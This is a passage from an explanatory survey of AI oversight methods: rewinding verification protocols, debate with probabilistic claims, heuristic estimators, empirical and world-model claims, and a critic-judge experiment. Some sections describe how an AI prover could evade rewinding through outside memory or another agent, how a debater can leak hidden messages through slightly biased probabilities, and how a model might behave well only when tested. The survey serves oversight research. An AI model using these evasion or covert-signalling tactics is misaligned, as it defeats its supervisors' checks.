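The prover works out a long, redundant encoding of the whole computation, including every answer from the oracle. It keeps the encoding instead of sending it, and the verifier saves the prover's state. The verifier then asks for one symbol of the encoding, restores the saved state, and asks for another. The prover has no memory of the earlier question, so it can't adapt its next reply to that question. The verifier uses the symbols to check that the computation follows from the recorded answers, and it checks a random sample of those answers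 against the oracle. As before, a false output requires more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers to be wrong.

This protects the verifier even against a prover with unlimited computing power, and it requires no cryptographic assumptions. Guan and colleagues consider such assumptions less safe than they used to be. They cite AI-discovered results from October 2026, still under review, that would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain search problems are. Other researchers have designed a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that works only if those results hold.

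Rewinding can also reduce the prover's work. In a test on an ordinary computation without an oracle, it made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster than Flock, a leading cryptographic proof system. Part of the gain came from avoiding hashing. The rewinding protocol can also use a lower security setting, because a cheating prover gets only one attempt, which the verifier sees, while someone attacking Flock can retry in private.

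### Seventy-six questions instead of 67 million

The oracle in the main experiment is a neural network like the judge in the 2018 debate experiment, which guessed a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. The computation gives the network many random sets of pixels from one image and checks whether more than half of its guesses match a proposed digit. Guan and colleagues used 50 images and increased the number of guesses from 256 to 2²⁶, about 67 million.

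The verifier needed a median of about 76 oracle queries, and the median stayed between 74 and 80 at every size, as the theory predicts. At each size, the output typically tolerated about 30% of guesses being wrong. If 30% of the recorded answers are false, 80 random checks miss all of them with probability 0.7⁸⁰, or less than one in a trillion, however long the list is.

Because the verifier had other work to do, it became faster than the plain computation only at about seven million guesses. At the largest size it took about an eighth of the time. The prover took about 60 times as long as the plain computation. The comparison puts the protocol at a disadvantage, because the researchers had calculated the network's guesses in advance and both methods only looked them up. If each query meant running a large model or asking a person, the number of queries would matter far more than the other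 work.

The experiment measures how much work the protocol takes on a task that doesn't need it. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier could have estimated the majority from about as many random guesses without any prover. The protocol is meant for computations that do more than count the answers, or that use earlier answers to choose later questions. They also selected images whose majorities were reasonably safe at the smallest size, so the results don't show how many realistic tasks are robust.

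The guarantee fails if the prover has memory that the verifier doesn't rewind. Suppose the prover is an AI agent that can write to a file on another machine. When the verifier asks for a symbol, the agent writes the question to the file, and after the rewind it reads the file. It can then make up the next symbol to fit what the verifier has already seen, so its replies no longer come from one fixed encoding. The agent could also use a message to another agent for the same purpose.

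Supervisors can guard against this by running the prover in a virtual machine that they control, with no outside access. If the prover needs the web and shared files to do its job, it can use them before the verifier saves its state, but it must then answer the verifier's questions without them. The guarantee depends on this isolation, which is a matter of computer security, not mathematics.

### Chains in which every link counts

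All these protocols reject or struggle with arguments that a few errors can overturn. The prover-estimator debate paper treats this as a reasonable limitation when the steps are fuzzy human judgments, as do Li and colleagues and Chen and colleagues.

Small doubts add up over a long argument. If an argument needs 1,000 independent judgments and each is right 99% of the time, the chance that all are right is about 0.004%.

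But sensitivity doesn't measure how reliable each answer is. Suppose the 1,000 steps are simple lookups, such as which version of a library a server runs, and each is right 99.999% of the time. The whole chain then has a 99% chance of being correct, but its sensitivity is still 1,000, so a protocol with a limit of 4 would reject it. The case for robustness applies to fuzzy answers, but many answers that no program can compute aren't fuzzy.

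The researchers' own examples also include fragile conclusions. Chen and colleagues begin with an AI system that drafts a legal contract, where a supervisor has to know that every passage is correct. Guan and colleagues begin with one that reads hundreds of pages of company records and identifies which laws the company broke. A single page can show that the company broke a law, so a verdict that it broke none depends on every page. Reviewers of code and safety plans often want the same kind of conclusion, that nothing is wrong.

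A supervisor can make such a conclusion robust by weakening it. For a contract of 500 passages, "every passage is correct" has a sensitivity of 500, while "at least 90% of the passages are correct" has a sensitivity of about 10. If the weaker claim is false, 43 random checks have a 99% chance of exposing it. But it can be true even if 50 passages are incorrect, so it doesn't rule out the one bad clause that a dishonest drafter needs.

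Chen and colleagues suggest using redundancy to create robustness, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, but they leave a formal treatment as an open problem. Redundancy makes each answer more reliable, but it doesn't make a chain less sensitive. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 links, and 99 people vote on each. Only 50 of the 9,900 votes need to be false to make one link false, so the sensitivity is 9,900/50, or 198, which is worse than 100 without voting. Using several complete chains doesn't help either. With a majority vote among nine separate chains of 100 links, a liar needs one false link in each of five chains, so the sensitivity is 900/5, or 180. Repetition protects against honest mistakes because they fall at random, but a liar can concentrate errors where they do the most damage.

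Even against honest mistakes, the votes have to be independent. According to the forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, if the errors of any two votes have a correlation of 0.01, then 100 votes are worth only about 50 independent ones, and even ten billion are worth no more than 100. The post suggests estimating the correlation from many past debates, though a liar could behave well until people trusted the estimate. Sampling and rewinding don't help here, because they compare the prover's answers with the oracle's, and the oracle itself is wrong.

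A machine verifier shortens the chain by checking all the formal steps itself. If the argument still needs 20 human judgments, a person can make all 20, and its sensitivity hardly matters. The verifier can't shorten the contract argument this way if a person has to judge each passage and the conclusion needs every judgment. In that case, the lower bound of Li and colleagues implies that no protocol that treats the person as a black box can save many judgments. A client may be willing to pay for 500 judgments on one important contract, but a developer who wanted to train a model on a million contracts would need 500 million.

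## Probabilistic and heuristic claims

The honest answer to a hard question is often "probably". A machine verifier can only accept or reject, so how it can handle such an answer depends on where the probability comes from.

A debater claims that a small circuit outputs 1 a quarter of the time when each of its three input bits is set by a coin flip. They can prove this by checking all eight possible inputs and showing that exactly two produce a 1. They can also run the circuit on 1,000 random inputs, which will nearly always give between 210 and 290 ones. Or they can work through the gates one at a time, multiplying probabilities and ignoring how the gates affect one another. For one such circuit, this method gives 47%.

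### Probabilities that a checker can prove

Lean checks the proof of a theorem about a probability like any other proof. For example, "This circuit outputs 1 with probability 1/4" is a statement about a sum over eight cases.

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues used Lean to check a theorem about how often a judge reaches the wrong verdict in a debate about random events. They represented each random process as a finite list of outcomes with probabilities, which avoids the technical conditions that integrals need. They advise readers who are unsure to trust the constants in the formal version, which differ from those in the paper.

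Such a proof can't contain a hidden flaw, but the specification still matters. The circuit outputs 1 when *y* is 0 and exactly one of *x* and *z* is 1. If the coin for *y* lands on 1 nine times out of ten, the true probability that the circuit outputs 1 is 5%, and the theorem about fair coins is still valid but doesn't apply.

### How small doubts add up

Outside mathematics, the steps of a long argument are often very likely to be right but not certain. If each of 30 independent steps is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 74%, and it falls to 29% if each is 96% likely.

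The 2020 debates depended on small differences in the probability assigned to each step. When the honest debater was almost sure of a step and the opponent put it at 96%, the disagreement looked minor but had a large effect over 30 steps. At 99.9% per step the conclusion is 97% likely, while at 96% it is probably false.

Such a disagreement is hard to settle from experience. To tell 99% from 96%, a judge would have to learn whether between 100 and 200 similar claims were true before the evidence favoured the right figure by 20 to 1.

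The figures of 74% and 29% also assume that mistakes are independent. Without this assumption, a verifier can still use the theorem that the chance of at least one step being wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances. If each of 30 steps has a 1% chance of being wrong, the sum is 30%, so the conclusion is at least 70% likely however the mistakes are related. At 4% per step the sum is 120%, so the theorem guarantees nothing. But if all 30 steps come from one textbook that is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the conclusion is 96% likely, the same as any single step.

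### Paying debaters for accurate probabilities

When debaters can answer with probabilities, a judge can't pick the winner by whose answer was closer to the outcome. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim whose honest probability is 98%, while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The dishonest debater is closer whenever the claim turns out true, which is 98% of the time. Training a model to win as often as possible would therefore teach it to exaggerate.

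They switched to a proper scoring rule, under which debaters get their best average score by stating the probability they actually believe. The rule compares the probabilities the two debaters gave to the actual outcome. In the version below, a debater gains one point if their probability is twice the other's, two points if it is four times the other's, and so on.

| Outcome | How often | Honest figure | Dishonest figure | Dishonest debater's gain |
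|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 98% | 98% | 99.99% | +0.03 |
| Claim is false | 2% | 2% | 0.01% | −7.64 |

The dishonest debater now loses 0.12 points on average, although they still come out ahead 98 times in 100.

The scoring rule needs an outcome, and in a debate the judge supplies it. If the honest debater gives a claim a 99.9% probability and the opponent gives it 96%, the honest debater scores better only if the judge considers the claim more than 98.9% likely. Judges in the 2020 debates often faced a threshold this high.

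A program that can determine the outcome exactly, such as a test runner, removes the judge's uncertainty, but the scores are still noisy. If the true figure is 99% and the opponent says 96%, an honest debater gains an average of 0.024 points per leaf but loses 2 points on a single unlucky outcome. It would take hundreds of debates in training to detect the difference.

### Answers that depend on each other

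Suppose the dishonest debater's case depends on two claims, A and B. The honest debater knows that at least one is false but not which, so assigns each claim a probability of 50%. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 25% chance that both claims are true, but the honest debater knows that the chance is zero.

Barnes and Christiano's solution was to make each answer conditional on the earlier ones. The honest debater says that A is 50% likely to be true, and that if A is true, B has no chance of being true.

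The same method works for an obfuscated argument with 30 steps, one of them false. Taken separately, each step has a 29/30 chance of being right, and multiplying these chances gives the false conclusion a probability of 36%. With conditional answers, the honest debater gives the first step a probability of 29/30, the second 28/29 if the first is right, and so on down to 1/2 and finally 0, so the product is correctly 0.

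The honest debater has now stated what they know without contradicting themselves, but they haven't found the false step. Their last answer is that step 30 must be false if the other 29 are true, and a judge can score that answer only after learning whether those 29 are true. Prover-estimator debate later used the same knowledge by having one debater bet against the other's joint probabilities.

### Debates about random processes

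People often disagree on the same question, and one person may answer it differently on another day. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore extended doubly-efficient debate to a random oracle, which answers "yes" to a given question with a fixed probability each time. For human judgment, that probability could be the share of raters who would say yes. The debaters dispute whether a computation using these answers outputs "yes" at least two thirds of the time.

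The opponent can no longer look for the first line where two transcripts differ, because two honest runs will differ too. The debaters argue about probabilities instead:

1. The proposing debater states the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1, given the bits so far.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two and drops any whole part, so the result is random if at least one debater chose at random.
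3. The next bit is 1 if the result is no greater than the stated probability, and 0 otherwise.
4. The opponent may stop the debate and challenge the stated probability. The judge then puts that one question to the oracle many times and compares the average with the stated figure.

If the opponent never stops the debate, the last bit is the verdict. In the caffeine review, the proposing debater might leave out a study and claim that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If the opponent objects, the judge asks raters, and the proposing debater wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters. This tests how many people see a flaw, which isn't quite the same as testing whether the study has one.

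A liar's best strategy is to make many errors, each too small for the judge to detect. Suppose a computation has 1,000 steps and outputs "yes" exactly when every step does, and each step is certain to output "yes". If a liar claims that each step does so with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, the implied probability of a final "yes" is about 37% instead of 100%.

The theorem therefore has a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much small changes can add up. A computation is *K*-Lipschitz if changing the oracle's probabilities by at most δ always changes the probability of the final "yes" by less than *K*δ. For the computation that needs 1,000 yeses, *K* is about 1,000. For a majority vote among very many raters, 75% of whom say yes, *K* is about 4, because the share would have to fall by 25 percentage points to reverse the result. *K* is the probabilistic counterpart of sensitivity,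 which applies to true-or-false answers.

Under this condition, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5, and repeating the debate widens the gap. The number of oracle queries grows with *K*², not with the length of the computation. The protocol saves work only if *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps, so it does not help with chains that need every step.

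The constants in the paper's version are large. With *K* = 1, a stated probability can be wrong by only about a sixth of a percentage point. The judge must ask the same question about 20 million times to measure it that precisely, which is infeasible with human raters.

A program that simulates a random process can give the right answer at least two thirds of the time, but then the judge may not need a debate. A verifier that runs the whole computation 83 times and takes the majority result is wrong less than 1% of the time. The verifier must choose the random numbers itself, though, because a debater who picks the seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator, can try a thousand seeds and submit the run that best supports their claim. A proof checker could confirm that this run took place exactly as described, and the result would still be misleading.

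### What a correct verdict can give away

In this protocol, the stated probabilities only have to be approximately right. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can use this freedom to pass on a message without losing the debate.

Their everyday example is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater argues correctly that it is, but selects evidence that points to neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. In the mathematical version, a debater who knows a hidden yes-or-no fact estimates every probability honestly, then adds a small amount Δ if the fact is "yes" or subtracts it if the fact is "no".

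Holland and colleagues prove two main results about this strategy, using *d* for 150*K* rounded up to a whole number:

- If Δ is below 1/(16*d*), the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the computation's true probability of outputting "yes".
- Over *T* rounds, the information that the judge could extract about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, until it reaches a fixed share of all there is to learn.

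The second result assumes that no step is nearly certain and that the judge starts out unsure about the fact. A larger bias leaks faster, but an honest opponent is more likely to catch it.

The leak is slow. With *K* = 1, the first result covers biases below 1/2400, and at that limit Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after almost six million rounds. The leak would matter mainly in very long debates, or if someone collected many transcripts that carried the same message.

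As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent also challenge the average error over the last *W* rounds, which exposes a steady bias of 1/(*d*√*W*) or more. A debater with such a bias wins at most one debate in 150, while an unbiased debater with a true claim still wins at least three in five. To cover biases just below 1/(16*d*), the window must be longer than 256 rounds, and the judge must sample the oracle for every round in it. The check averages errors with their signs, so a debater who alternated between positive and negative errors in a pattern the reader knew could still pass. Holland and colleagues present the check as a limit on one strategy, not as a guarantee of confidentiality.

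The verdict stays correct, so none of this hides a flaw. The message reaches people who later read the transcript, but it has no effect on a machine verifier that only accepts or rejects.

### The presumption of independence

Some questions allow neither a proof nor a useful sample. For example, the hash function SHA-256 can turn a 256-bit input into 256 output bits. Nobody knows how to prove whether any input of that length makes all the output bits 0, and a search could take 2²⁵⁶ attempts. But if every output bit behaves like a separate coin flip, the chance that such an input exists is about 63%.

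Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe the rule behind such estimates. If you know how likely two events are but nothing about how they are related, you estimate the chance that both happen by multiplying their probabilities. You then revise the estimate if someone points out a connection. The three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit.

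"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" (2022) sets out the goal of building a machine verifier for claims that something is probably true, called a heuristic estimator. It would take a statement and a set of arguments and always return a best guess, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict without a proof. The paper lists six properties a good estimator should have. For example, repeating an argument shouldn't change the estimate, and the estimate should never contradict a proof the estimator has been given. The paper reports no known estimator with all six.

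The rule can work well in number theory. Around a million, about one number in 14 is prime. Multiplying the probabilities gives roughly 5,200 pairs of primes below a million that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. The actual number is 8,169, so the estimate is the right order of magnitude. The same calculation gives 5,200 pairs of primes that differ by one, but there is only one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

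### An estimate with no false step

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the danger with a circuit whose estimate is 30/64, or 47%, when the true probability is 2/8. The circuit below reproduces their numbers:

| Gate | Outputs 1 when | Estimate | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | exactly one of *x* and *z* is 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *p* | *x* or *y* is 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| *q* | *y* or *z* is 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
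| *a* | *s* and *p* are both 1 | 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 | 3/8 |
| *b* | *s* and *q* are both 1 | 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Output | exactly one of *a* and *b* is 1 | 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64 | 2/8 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, and the last row uses the same rule that gives the exact answer for *a* and *b*. The rule fails at the output because *a* and *b* both depend on *s* and so tend to be 1 together, which the estimate left out. Including the fact that *a* and *b* are both 1 a quarter of the time corrects it: 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/4.

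A proof checker would accept the true theorem "if *a* and *b* are independent, the output is 1 with probability 30/64". A judge could expose the error by requiring the debater to prove that *a* and *b* are independent. But the same requirement would rule out the heuristic estimate of how many pairs of primes differ by two, which assumes that whether one number is prime is independent of whether the other is. That assumption is false because a prime above 2 is odd, so the number two above it is also odd and therefore twice as likely to be prime. Yet all the known corrections together raise the estimate by only about 30%. A useful heuristic argument can therefore contain independence claims that are strictly false, and a checker that rejects every false claim would reject the harmless ones along with those that make an estimate badly wrong.

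Sometimes an omission produces an impossible result. Suppose three quantities *X*, *Y* and *Z* each have mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance, a measure of how strongly two quantities move together, is 0.9 for *X* and *Y* and also for *Y* and *Z*. If an estimator sets the unknown covariance of *X* and *Z* to zero, it calculates the average of (*X* − 2*Y* + *Z*)² as −1.2, although a square can't be negative. Setting that covariance to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 gives 0.42. A program can catch errors that produce impossible values, but this check wouldn't flag an estimate of 47% for a circuit's probability, because that value is possible.

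### Arguments chosen to mislead

A debater can also mislead an estimator using only correct proofs. Suppose the estimator has to estimate the sum of 300 numbers that are slow to compute. A hundred of them are +2 and the other 200 are −1, so the sum is 0. Each argument proves the value of one number, and the estimator counts every number it hasn't seen as 0, which is the average. A debater who wants a high estimate gives proofs only for numbers that are +2. After 50 arguments, the estimate is 100 instead of 0.

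Adding an opponent doesn't solve this. If the two sides take turns, the opponent can subtract only 1 for every 2 that the first debater adds, so the estimate rises to 100 after 100 turns each. The first debater then runs out of arguments, but the opponent needs another 100 turns to bring the estimate back to 0, so the estimate is correct only after all 300 arguments.

Christiano and colleagues describe an infinite version, with later numbers counting for less, in which the true sum is finite but the estimate grows without limit as the debate goes on. Knowing a bound in advance doesn't help either. They construct a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, and show that well-chosen arguments could push a reasonable estimator back and forth between the ends of that range indefinitely.

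Later arguments therefore can't be relied on to correct earlier ones. Christiano and colleagues conclude that a robust estimate would have to consider how the arguments were selected. If a debater presents the strongest case they could find, the absence of a stronger one is also evidence. An estimator that uses only the content of the arguments can't take this into account. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the problem affected only badly behaved quantities, but wrote that it would call the whole project into question if it affected every quantity.

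A verifier that can pick which of the 300 numbers to compute avoids the problem by picking at random, which favours neither side. This is sampling again, so it works only for events common enough to appear in the sample.

### Estimates that beat sampling

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes how the group turned to a more concrete goal, predicting the outputs of neural networks better than random sampling can. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved this for one simple kind of network in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) passes numbers through a series of layers, and the weights in their networks are random.

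The program starts with a description of the inputs' distribution and works out how each layer changes the averages, the covariances and, given enough computing time, more complicated relationships. It never runs the network on an example, and it treats the relationships it doesn't track as zero. In a layer *n* units wide, the covariance between two units is typically about 1/√*n*, so omitting these relationships causes little error in a wide network.

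In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was largest for rare events, which sampling hardly ever encounters. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and high enough precision, their method needs less computation than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the width. The proof covers networks in which each unit applies a polynomial activation function to its input.

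This turns a heuristic into a theorem about the average error over random weights. However, trained weights aren't random, and a debater who could choose the network could build in exactly the relationship that the program leaves out.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes more broadly that what it calls the matching sampling principle holds. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents this principle as a conjecture that a method using a network's structure can estimate whatever random sampling can, at least as well. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator would have to remain reliable under adversarial pressure, because this training can lower the estimate either by making the model safer or by leading it to behaviour that the estimator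 overlooks. ARC hasn't built such an estimator.

### Omission and obfuscation

A proof checker rejects an obfuscated argument because the false step has no proof. An estimate can mislead without containing a false step, so a verifier can check every line and find nothing wrong. To refute such an estimate, the honest debater has to add something it left out.

Barnes and Christiano treated a similar trick in their debates as a separate problem. A dishonest debater could make several true claims that together gave a false impression, and the rules forced the honest debater to dispute one of the claims. They solved this by also asking in every round which overall answer is better, given all the answers so far. The honest debater could then dispute the impression itself. This is enough for the primes that differ by one, since the honest debater can end the debate by pointing out that one of them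 is always even.

But the honest debater may not know what is missing. Suppose a program fails whenever two scrambled 40-bit signals agree, and a hidden common source makes them agree once in a billion runs. The signals look unrelated, so the estimated failure rate is 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. An honest debater who has logged three failures in three billion runs has good reason to think the estimate is wrong but can't say why. The judge can rerun the three failing inputs but can't tell whether they came up by chance or the debater searched for them. The liar can reply that nobody has named a connection between the signals.

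The honest debater is in the same position in the factoring dispute. The two cases match exactly if the judge makes the liar state every presumption of independence as a claim. An estimate for a program with a million gates might then contain a million such claims, many slightly false and a few fatal to the estimate. A default guess about independence replaces the "I don't know" of the two-oracle model.

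Leaving out a correlation is therefore a different way to mislead, but it can put the honest debater in the same difficulty. For common events, a machine verifier can avoid this by running the process itself. But it would need about three billion runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a billion runs.

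## Empirical claims: tests, data and models of the world

A machine verifier can run a program three billion times and measure how often the program fails on those inputs, but the runs don't show whether the inputs resemble those the program will receive in use. Claims such as "this drug works" and "this system will behave safely" pose the same problem, because their truth depends on things outside the computer.

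### What a program can check

Consider a company that claims its drug lowers blood pressure and submits the trial data, the analysis code and a paper. A program can check part of each step:

| Step | What a program can check | What it has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | The file still matches the hash that the company published | Nurses measured real patients and recorded what they saw |
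| Random assignment | The list of who gets the drug comes from an agreed random seed | Patients took the tablets on the list |
| Statistics | The code produces the reported numbers | The statistical assumptions fit these patients |
| Choice of analysis | The analysis matches a plan with an earlier date | Nobody had seen the results when they wrote the plan |
| Conclusion | The conclusion follows from the numbers by a stated rule | Future patients will respond like those in the trial |

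Tests of an AI system have similar limits. If a system has no failures in 10,000 conversations drawn at random from real use, its failure rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. At that rate, it could still fail in 30,000 of the next 100 million conversations. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests and in use, but a model that can recognise a test might behave well only when tested.

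### One course out of twenty

A university tests whether caffeine improves exam results. It runs the same trial in 20 courses, each with 100 different students, half of whom get caffeine tablets and half placebos. In this example, caffeine has no effect. Students' marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, so the averages of the two groups in a course still differ by chance, usually by a point or two.

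In organic chemistry, the caffeine group happens to score 4.4 points higher. A dishonest debater writes a paper about that course alone and publishes the course's 100 marks with the analysis code. The difference is 2.2 times its standard error of 2 points, which gives a p-value of 0.028. If caffeine did nothing, a difference at least this large would occur 2.8% of the time. Researchers often treat anything below 5% as evidence of an effect.

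A machine verifier reruns the code and gets 4.4 and 0.028, and a proof checker can confirm the theorem behind the p-value. The paper's conclusion is wrong even though all its numbers are correct.

The theorem requires the researcher to choose the analysis without looking at the results, but the debater picked the best result from 20 courses. If caffeine does nothing, the chance that at least one of 20 courses gives a p-value of 0.028 or lower is 1 − 0.972²⁰, or 43%. The result is therefore unremarkable, but the other 19 courses do not appear in the paper, the data or the code.

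An analyst has similar freedom with a single dataset, and can choose which exam to count, which students to exclude and which differences between the groups to correct for. Six yes-or-no choices allow 64 analyses. Their results are correlated, so the formula above doesn't apply, but the best of the 64 will still look better than a typical one. People can make these choices in good faith, one at a time, without noticing that the results are influencing them.

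A verifier has some defences:

- **Running every analysis.** With all 2,000 marks, it can compare the groups in every course and in all courses together. The standard error of the overall difference is only about half a point, so a real effect of 4.4 points would be obvious.
- **Holding back data.** It can keep a random half of each course's marks secret while the debater picks a course, then test that course on the secret half. If caffeine does nothing, the debater succeeds only 2.5% of the time, however many courses they tried.
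- **Fixing the plan in advance.** It can require a hash of the analysis plan before the trial starts. A debater could prepare 20 plans and later reveal one, so a public registry has to list every plan they submit.

None of these works if the other 1,900 marks never reach the verifier, which can't detect from 100 marks that more exist. In a debate, the opponent can ask how many courses took part, and cross-examination makes it harder to evade the question. An opponent who already knows about the other courses wins easily. This is concealment, not obfuscation, since the liar knows exactly where the flaw is.

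Selective evidence comes closer to obfuscation when nobody selected it on purpose. Suppose laboratories test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. Their studies detect 80% of the true ones and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones, which gives 80 true findings and 45 false ones. If journals publish only positive results, 36% of the published findings are false, even though every laboratory was honest and every calculation reproduces. If an argument needs ten of these findings to be true, there is about a 1% chance that they all are. Both debaters can work this out, but neither can tell which findings are false without repeating the studies. An argument that needed only a majority of many such findings to be true would be much more likely to hold.

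### Automated reviewers of research

Language models can look for flaws that no fixed rule describes, and they have become much better at it. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how many errors models find in papers that estimate the effects of public policies. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, found around 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% of the errors in the part of the benchmark with one error per paper. The lowest cost of finding half the errors also fell by a factor of roughly 90 within a year.

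The 99% figure doesn't measure how many false alarms the model raises. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested that with an earlier model. These reviewers are trained models, not machine verifiers in the strict sense, so a liar can search for flaws they miss. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that errors in empirical work are generally hard to locate.

But the organic chemistry paper might contain no error for a reviewer to find. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* described an assessment of 135 AI-generated papers. The researchers found integrity defects in 114 of them, and none of the 135 met all the criteria that scientists had set. The article presents this as a sign that checking the final manuscript can establish little.

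Supervisors can record every command an AI researcher runs, which they can seldom do with people. If an agent can reach the data only from a machine they control, a program can count the agent's comparisons from the log. If the agent tested 20 courses, the log would show all 20. It wouldn't show whether someone had selected the data before the agent received it.

### Proofs about a model of the world

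A trial measures how an AI system has behaved, but a supervisor needs to predict whether it will behave safely. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes backing such predictions with proofs. In this proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the system meets the specification as long as the world behaves as the model describes.

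A simplified insulin pump shows how a proof can be valid even though its world model is wrong. In the world model, one unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by at most 50 points, and the specification requires that blood sugar never fall below 70. The control program aims for 120, so at a reading of 300 it gives 3.6 units. A proof checker can confirm that the patient's blood sugar never drops below 120 in this model. But some patients respond more strongly after exercise. If each unit lowers their blood sugar by 80 points, 3.6 units take it from 300 to 12, which could kill them.

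Defenders of the approach can reply that a world model can be inaccurate as long as it is cautious. If the model allows for drops of up to 100 points per unit, the program can give at most 2.3 units at a reading of 300. The patient who loses 80 points per unit then ends up at 116, safely above the limit. This slows treatment for everyone else, since a patient who loses 50 points per unit only gets down to 185.

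A proof also covers every case in the model, however rare. Engineers can write the world model before anyone submits a proof, test its predictions against measurements and reuse it for other systems. The pump can keep testing the model by comparing each reading with the prediction, and can switch to a simple fallback when they disagree. The model also gives an operator a clearer list of what the system relies on than test results alone do.

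The world model is itself a long claim without a proof. A few numbers may be enough to model a pump, but a model for an AI system that gives advice or writes software would have to cover how people react to what they read and what they do with the code. Evidence for such claims comes from data and judgment, so it has all the difficulties of the caffeine trial.

Doubts about the model also limit the guarantee. The chance of harm is at most the chance that the model is wrong plus the chance of harm if it is right. If a proof puts the chance of harm at one in a million when the model is right, but the model has a 1% chance of being wrong, the proof guarantees only that the overall chance of harm is at most about 1%.

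A long model can hide flaws in the same way as an obfuscated argument. If it contains 100,000 statements, each 99.99% likely to be true, ten will be false on average, and both debaters may know this without knowing which ten. The judge can't refuse all such assumptions, as it could in pure mathematics, because predictions require a model. Many of the false statements may be harmless, but an AI system that searches for the most effective plan with a safety proof will tend to find plans that depend on the harmful ones, because the model wrongly implies that those plans are safe.

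In 2020, Barnes and Christiano mentioned a related idea called learning the prior. A computer searches for background statements that people find plausible and that predict the available data well. A set of statements that captured all the information in a large model would be too long for anyone to read, so people would need debate or a similar method to judge whether it is plausible.

Dalrymple went on to lead Safeguarded AI, a British government research programme to develop tools for this approach. Some of the clearest progress since 2024 has come when the world being modelled is a system that engineers built to a specification. The proofs by Anthropic and Theorem about open-source libraries fit the proposal, with a RISC-V processor and a formal description of Linux as the world. Engineers can compare a model like that with the real machine millions of times using random inputs, which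 they can't do with a model of a hospital.

The Alignment Research Center's plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe doesn't require a proof, but it has similar requirements. One is a description of the inputs the model will receive in use, which often exists only as a large collection of examples. Another is a mathematical function that scores the model's outputs, or the resulting states of the world, as better or worse. Someone has to define this function even if it is far too slow to use in practice.

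### Does a critic help a weaker judge?

When no rule covers a flaw, the judge needs someone to point it out. In May 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested whether an AI critic can do this for a weaker AI judge (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*). They chose tasks whose answers a program can check, so that they could score the judge's verdicts. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one.

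One model, the proposer, solves the problem and defends its solution. The critic decides whether it agrees and argues for its view. Both speak twice, and neither sees what the other says in the same round. The judge then labels the solution correct or incorrect. In the comparison setting, called consultancy, the judge hears only the proposer before labelling the solution.

A judge can look accurate just by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves them all is right 70% of the time but gets a macro-F1 of only 41%. The last column shows how many percentage points debate added to this score:

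| Task | Debaters (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

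The two small differences could easily be due to chance. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critic typically gave the judge something to check, such as an input on which the program fails.

Elasky and colleagues found that pairings succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked what the critic said. The gpt-oss judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion as if it were testimony, instead of checking it. Among its correct verdicts, the share in which it worked through the problem itself fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

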